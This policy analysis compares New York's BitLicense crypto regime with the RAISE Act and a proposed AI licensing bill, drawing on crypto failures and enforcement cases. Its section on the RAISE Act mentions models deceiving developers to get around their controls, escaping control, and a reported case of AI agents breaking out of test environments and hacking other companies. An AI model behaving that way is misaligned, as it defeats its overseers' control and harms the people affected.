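Voyager, a crypto broker, went bankrupt in July 2022. DFS told the bankruptcy court that Voyager had "illegally operated" in New York by signing up customers there without a license, according to Kitco's *U.S. regulators move to block Binance.US from acquiring Voyager's assets* (2023). Celsius, which took cryptocurrency deposits and lent them out, failed the same year. In a complaint quoted by OffshoreAlert (2023), New York's attorney general, Letitia James, accused Celsius's founder of defrauding "more than 26,000 New Yorkers". James described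 one victim as a disabled veteran who lost $36,000 in savings, according to Banking Dive.

Harris had told the Brookings audience that DFS could keep unlicensed companies from reaching New York. Voyager and Celsius show that it sometimes failed. The license kept out a company that was willing to wait for permission, but gave much less protection against companies that operated without it.

Voyager planned to transfer its customers' accounts to Binance.US, which lacked the necessary licenses in four states, including New York. Customers in those states would have had to wait up to six months to find out whether they could receive cryptocurrency or only cash, according to the *Decision Regarding (1) Approval of the Debtors' Disclosure Statement* from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. At the judge's suggestion, the companies agreed to let these customers take cash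 after three months, as customers elsewhere could. DFS objected that the plan discriminated against New Yorkers, but its own licensing rule was one reason they were treated differently.

### Losses and penalties at firms DFS supervised

New Yorkers could also lose access to their money at a company that DFS had approved. Gemini, a New York trust company, ran a program called Earn, through which customers lent cryptocurrency to Genesis Global Capital for interest. DFS had approved the program, according to Fortune (2024).

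At the Brookings event on November 15, 2022, Harris said that DFS's power to approve new products had kept New Yorkers safer than other Americans. The next day, Genesis Global Capital halted withdrawals, and Earn customers could not get their money back. Genesis later went bankrupt. Prior approval, the provision that Brito and Dourado had most wanted DFS to drop, was directly tested in this case and did not prevent the failure.

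Earn customers did better than many victims of the 2022 failures. In February 2024, Gemini agreed with DFS to return at least $1.1 billion to them through the Genesis bankruptcy, contribute $40 million to the bankruptcy, and pay a $37 million fine, according to Claims Journal (2024). PYMNTS's *New York DFS Announces Settlement With Gemini Trust* reported that Gemini said customers would receive over $1.8 billion, $700 million more than their assets were worth when withdrawals stopped. The increase reflected higher cryptocurrency prices. DFS could pressure Gemini because it supervised the company, but Gemini contributed little compared with the bankruptcy.

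DFS has penalized several other companies under its supervision:

- Robinhood paid $30 million in 2022, in DFS's first crypto enforcement action. Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement soon afterwards, according to Axios' *New York regulator reminds BitLicense holders to follow the rules* (2023).
- Genesis Global Trading, a BitLicense holder and sister company of the failed lender, paid $8 million for failures that left it open to illicit activity and cyberattacks, according to the New York Department of Financial Services' *Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris Announces $8 Million Penalty Against Genesis Global Trading*.
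- Paxos, a trust company, agreed in August 2025 to $48.5 million in penalties and compliance spending. DFS had accused it of weak money-laundering controls and of failing to vet its partner Binance properly, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures*.

Both sides can cite these penalties, which show that licensed companies broke the rules but also that DFS could examine them and make them pay. Apart from Gemini's, the penalties mostly concerned controls against crime and hacking, and are not evidence that customers lost money.

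DFS was slow to enforce its rules, and imposed its first crypto penalty seven years after the BitLicense took effect. Harris said the crypto unit had only three people when she arrived in 2021 and more than 50 by November 2022. Blockworks reported that even after that expansion, a January 2024 audit by the state comptroller found "limited assurance" that DFS was adequately overseeing BitLicense applicants and holders. The attorney general's staff also cited Earn's collapse as evidence of DFS's shortcomings, although James was seeking wider powers over crypto for her own office.

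## How closely state AI laws resemble the BitLicense

A New York bill that has not passed would license AI much as DFS licenses virtual currency. The RAISE Act, which is already law in New York, does not require a license. It makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and file their details with DFS, but they can release a model without waiting for approval. The fourth premise, that a state AI license would share the BitLicense's design and conditions, is therefore largely true of the bill but mostly false of the RAISE Act.

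### The bill that would license AI

Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced the bill in October 2023 as A8195. According to the New York State Senate, it did not get past the Assembly's science and technology committee that session. It returned in 2025 as A3356 and remains a proposal. Vanel has recommended the BitLicense as a model for federal cryptocurrency law, so he evidently does not see it as a warning.

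The New York State Senate's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, in its 2025 text, would require a license to operate any "high-risk" AI system in the state. Developers of autonomous weapons would need a license before starting work. The very broad definition of high risk covers any system that can significantly harm a person's finances, privacy or emotional interests. The listed examples include software that scores credit, stores patient records, profiles people for targeted advertising or assists decisions at any government agency. The bill has no exemption for small firms.

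Under the bill, the Secretary of State, not DFS, would decide on applications. The secretary could refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence. DFS makes a similar inquiry into BitLicense applicants. An advisory council, with four members from the AI industry, could recommend an outcome but not impose one. The bill sets no deadline for deciding a first application.

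Each licensee would need an ethics board of at least five people from outside its management, and the board would report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely. The licensee would also have to keep logs of the system's operation for ten years, submit its source code for periodic state review, and be able to shut the system down.

The bill is stricter than the BitLicense about published code. The BitLicense leaves people free to write and distribute software, but the bill treats a website that hosts the public code of a high-risk system as the system's operator, so the host would need the license.

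The general civil penalty could be as large as the money gained from a violation or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. An employee who willfully let high-risk source code spread beyond control would commit a felony, as would one who knowingly operated a prohibited system, such as a weapon without meaningful human control.

### What the RAISE Act requires

The RAISE Act was originally stricter. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, PYMNTS reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought the Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the Act's whole text and removed the prohibition.

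The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the Act's main fines do not apply to them.

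A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds when a model proves dangerous, and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

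The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with," each release. The Act gives DFS no power to block a release over an assessment it finds unconvincing.

However, the framework is more than a disclosure, because the state can fine a company for violating its own framework. If a developer promised not to release a certain kind of model without extra safeguards and then released one without them, it would violate the Act. The developer could instead change the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

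Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which is defined more narrowly than the phrase suggests. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception counts without any injury if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the risk of catastrophe materially increases. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, described recent cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Some of those cases might not have met the definition.

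The Act's disclosure requirement is the part that most resembles the BitLicense. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company also lists every owner of five percent or more, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least half. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

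This is registration, because the Act does not tell officials to judge whether the company is fit to operate and gives them no grounds for rejecting it. They control the form and what goes in it, so they could presumably refuse an incomplete filing, but they could not delay a complete one while they investigated the company. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty. That yearly total is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

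For the more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident or making misleading claims about safety, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

A new office inside DFS, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the system. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers have until January 1 to register. It may write rules to carry out the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

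The similar transparency laws in California and Illinois do not require a license either. California's took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

### Five points of comparison

| | BitLicense | Licensing bill (A3356) | RAISE Act |
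|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small firms | Covered | Covered | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Leaving one state | Fairly easy | Depends on the product | Easy for a chatbot, harder for a model inside other products |
| Does leaving protect residents? | Often | Often | Hardly, for catastrophic harm |
| Who runs it | DFS | Department of State | DFS |

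The bill would require the secretary's written consent before a licensee released a change to how its system makes decisions or added new features. Minor updates would be exempt. If the secretary did not answer within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the change would count as approved. The BitLicense has no such default, so the bill is less restrictive for companies on this point.

If a rewrite amounted to a new version, the secretary would have 180 business days to review it and could take up to 180 more days, about 14 months in all. Leading AI developers release new models much faster than that, so Brito and Dourado's objection to requiring approval for material changes applies more strongly to AI developers under the bill than it did to bitcoin exchanges. The bill's wording also fits AI poorly because it covers changes to source code. Developers often change a model's behavior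 by training it further, which alters its numerical parameters and may leave the code unchanged.

The revenue threshold matters because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's money. Suppose complying with a rule costs $100,000, Bitstamp's estimate for a BitLicense application. A startup that has raised $500,000 from its first investors would spend 20 percent of that money, while a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of its revenue.

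Complying with the RAISE Act may well cost a large developer more than $100,000, since it must maintain a detailed framework, send DFS regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and help pay for the office, whose cost will be split among few companies. A developer with high revenue may also have no profit. But even a cost of $5 million would be only one percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. That BitQuick and other small firms left New York over costs is therefore weak evidence of what such a company would do.

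They are a better guide to the licensing bill. A two-person startup with a credit-scoring tool would need to recruit five outsiders for its ethics board. The study that found more investment in young New York crypto firms after the BitLicense gives some reason to doubt that the result would be disastrous, though it did not test a rule like this one.

**Ease of withdrawal.** As with the BitLicense, a company could not avoid the RAISE Act just by moving its office to New Jersey, because the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company could block New Yorkers from its chatbot, as Genesis Mining blocked New York internet addresses. Withdrawing a model would be harder if hospitals, banks and software companies had built it into their own products, or if people could download it and run it themselves.

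Leaving New York would also save an AI developer little, because the developer would still have to write the same framework for California. Kraken, by contrast, could avoid the BitLicense's costs by leaving. Anyone predicting that the RAISE Act will drive developers away therefore needs a reason beyond the BitLicense precedent, such as an expectation that New York's rules will become much stricter than California's.

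Being unable to open an account at FTX US protected New Yorkers from losing money in one. An AI developer's withdrawal from New York would offer no comparable protection against the dangers the RAISE Act addresses. New Yorkers would lose a useful product and still face most of the risk. If someone in Ohio used a model to help create a dangerous virus, New Yorkers could catch it even if the developer had blocked every user in New York.

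The licensing bill is closer to the BitLicense in this respect, because many of the systems it classifies as high-risk harm the people they are used on. A New York patient is safer if a bad diagnostic system stays out of New York's hospitals. This makes the case for state licensing stronger for ordinary AI products than for catastrophic risk, although those products also come from the small firms that licensing would burden most.

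DIGIT had only one full-time hire in late September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. The hire, Marc Gilman, was a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that existing DFS staff were also working on the law and that more people would join the office soon. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit in November to enforce the Act.

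A slow DIGIT would not keep a model off the market, whereas applicants for the early BitLicense waited years for an understaffed DFS. The more likely failure is that nobody with the right expertise reads the reports properly, which would leave the public less safe than the law implies. Under the licensing bill, the Department of State would face both delays and a lack of expertise, since it would have to review source code and decide whether companies could operate.

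### Could reporting turn into permission?

The best argument for treating the RAISE Act as a step toward a BitLicense is that New York might expand it. Once an office exists, has a list of companies and can charge them for its costs, lawmakers can add powers more easily than they could have created the whole system at once. DFS created the BitLicense itself, by regulation, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may seek a leading role in AI like the one it took in cybersecurity.

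Hochul has said she will explore ways to build on the Act, and Spangler reported that the state might look into requiring a "kill switch" to shut AI systems down. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed second version of the law would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent, state-licensed audits, and potentially limit the computing power companies use.

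An audit requirement could still count as a reporting rule if companies were free to release a model whatever the auditor found. If a model had to pass the audit before release, the requirement would work much like a license, even though a private firm made the decision. A limit on computing power would restrict development directly.

The March amendments loosened the Act by removing the one provision that had directly restricted release. DFS also could not easily use the Act to create a license as it did with the BitLicense in 2015, because the extra requirements the Act mentions are for reporting and publication. A licensing system would probably need a new statute. The legislature did pass one for lenders that let shoppers pay in installments, and DFS has proposed rules under which they would need licenses, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Unveils Sweeping Regulatory Framework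 for Buy-Now-Pay-Later Lenders* (2026). That statute shows that legislators know how to require a license and are not opposed to licensing new industries, but they did not require one for frontier AI.

Opponents' other main complaint is that one state's rules can bind the whole country. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". This complaint is stronger against state AI laws than it was against the BitLicense. An exchange could run one service for New York and another for everyone else, but a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for New Yorkers, and its safety framework would naturally cover the same model everywhere. New York and California now require the same framework, so their demands on that point do not conflict, though a second RAISE Act could change that.

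Supporters reply that the covered companies can afford to comply and that the harm the law addresses would cross state borders. According to the Act's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the extra work is modest. The point about borders also supports a national law, but supporters answer that Congress has not passed one and that New York's reports could help other states in the meantime. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If so, putting the office inside DFS would have a practical advantage.

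The supporters have the stronger case on the law as it stands. The opponents' warning would be much more convincing if New York required models to pass an audit before release.

### Federal preemption

Federal law could preempt, or override, state AI laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and mentioned preemption a dozen times. According to Spangler, the order also announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy.

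An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The RAISE Act remains in force unless Congress passes a law that overrides it or a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Neither the order nor the task force had stopped New York from implementing it by the second half of November 2026, when companies could already register and the attorney general was setting up her enforcement unit.

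If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as New York's, the Act also allows DIGIT to let developers follow those instead, as long as they send the state copies of their reports.
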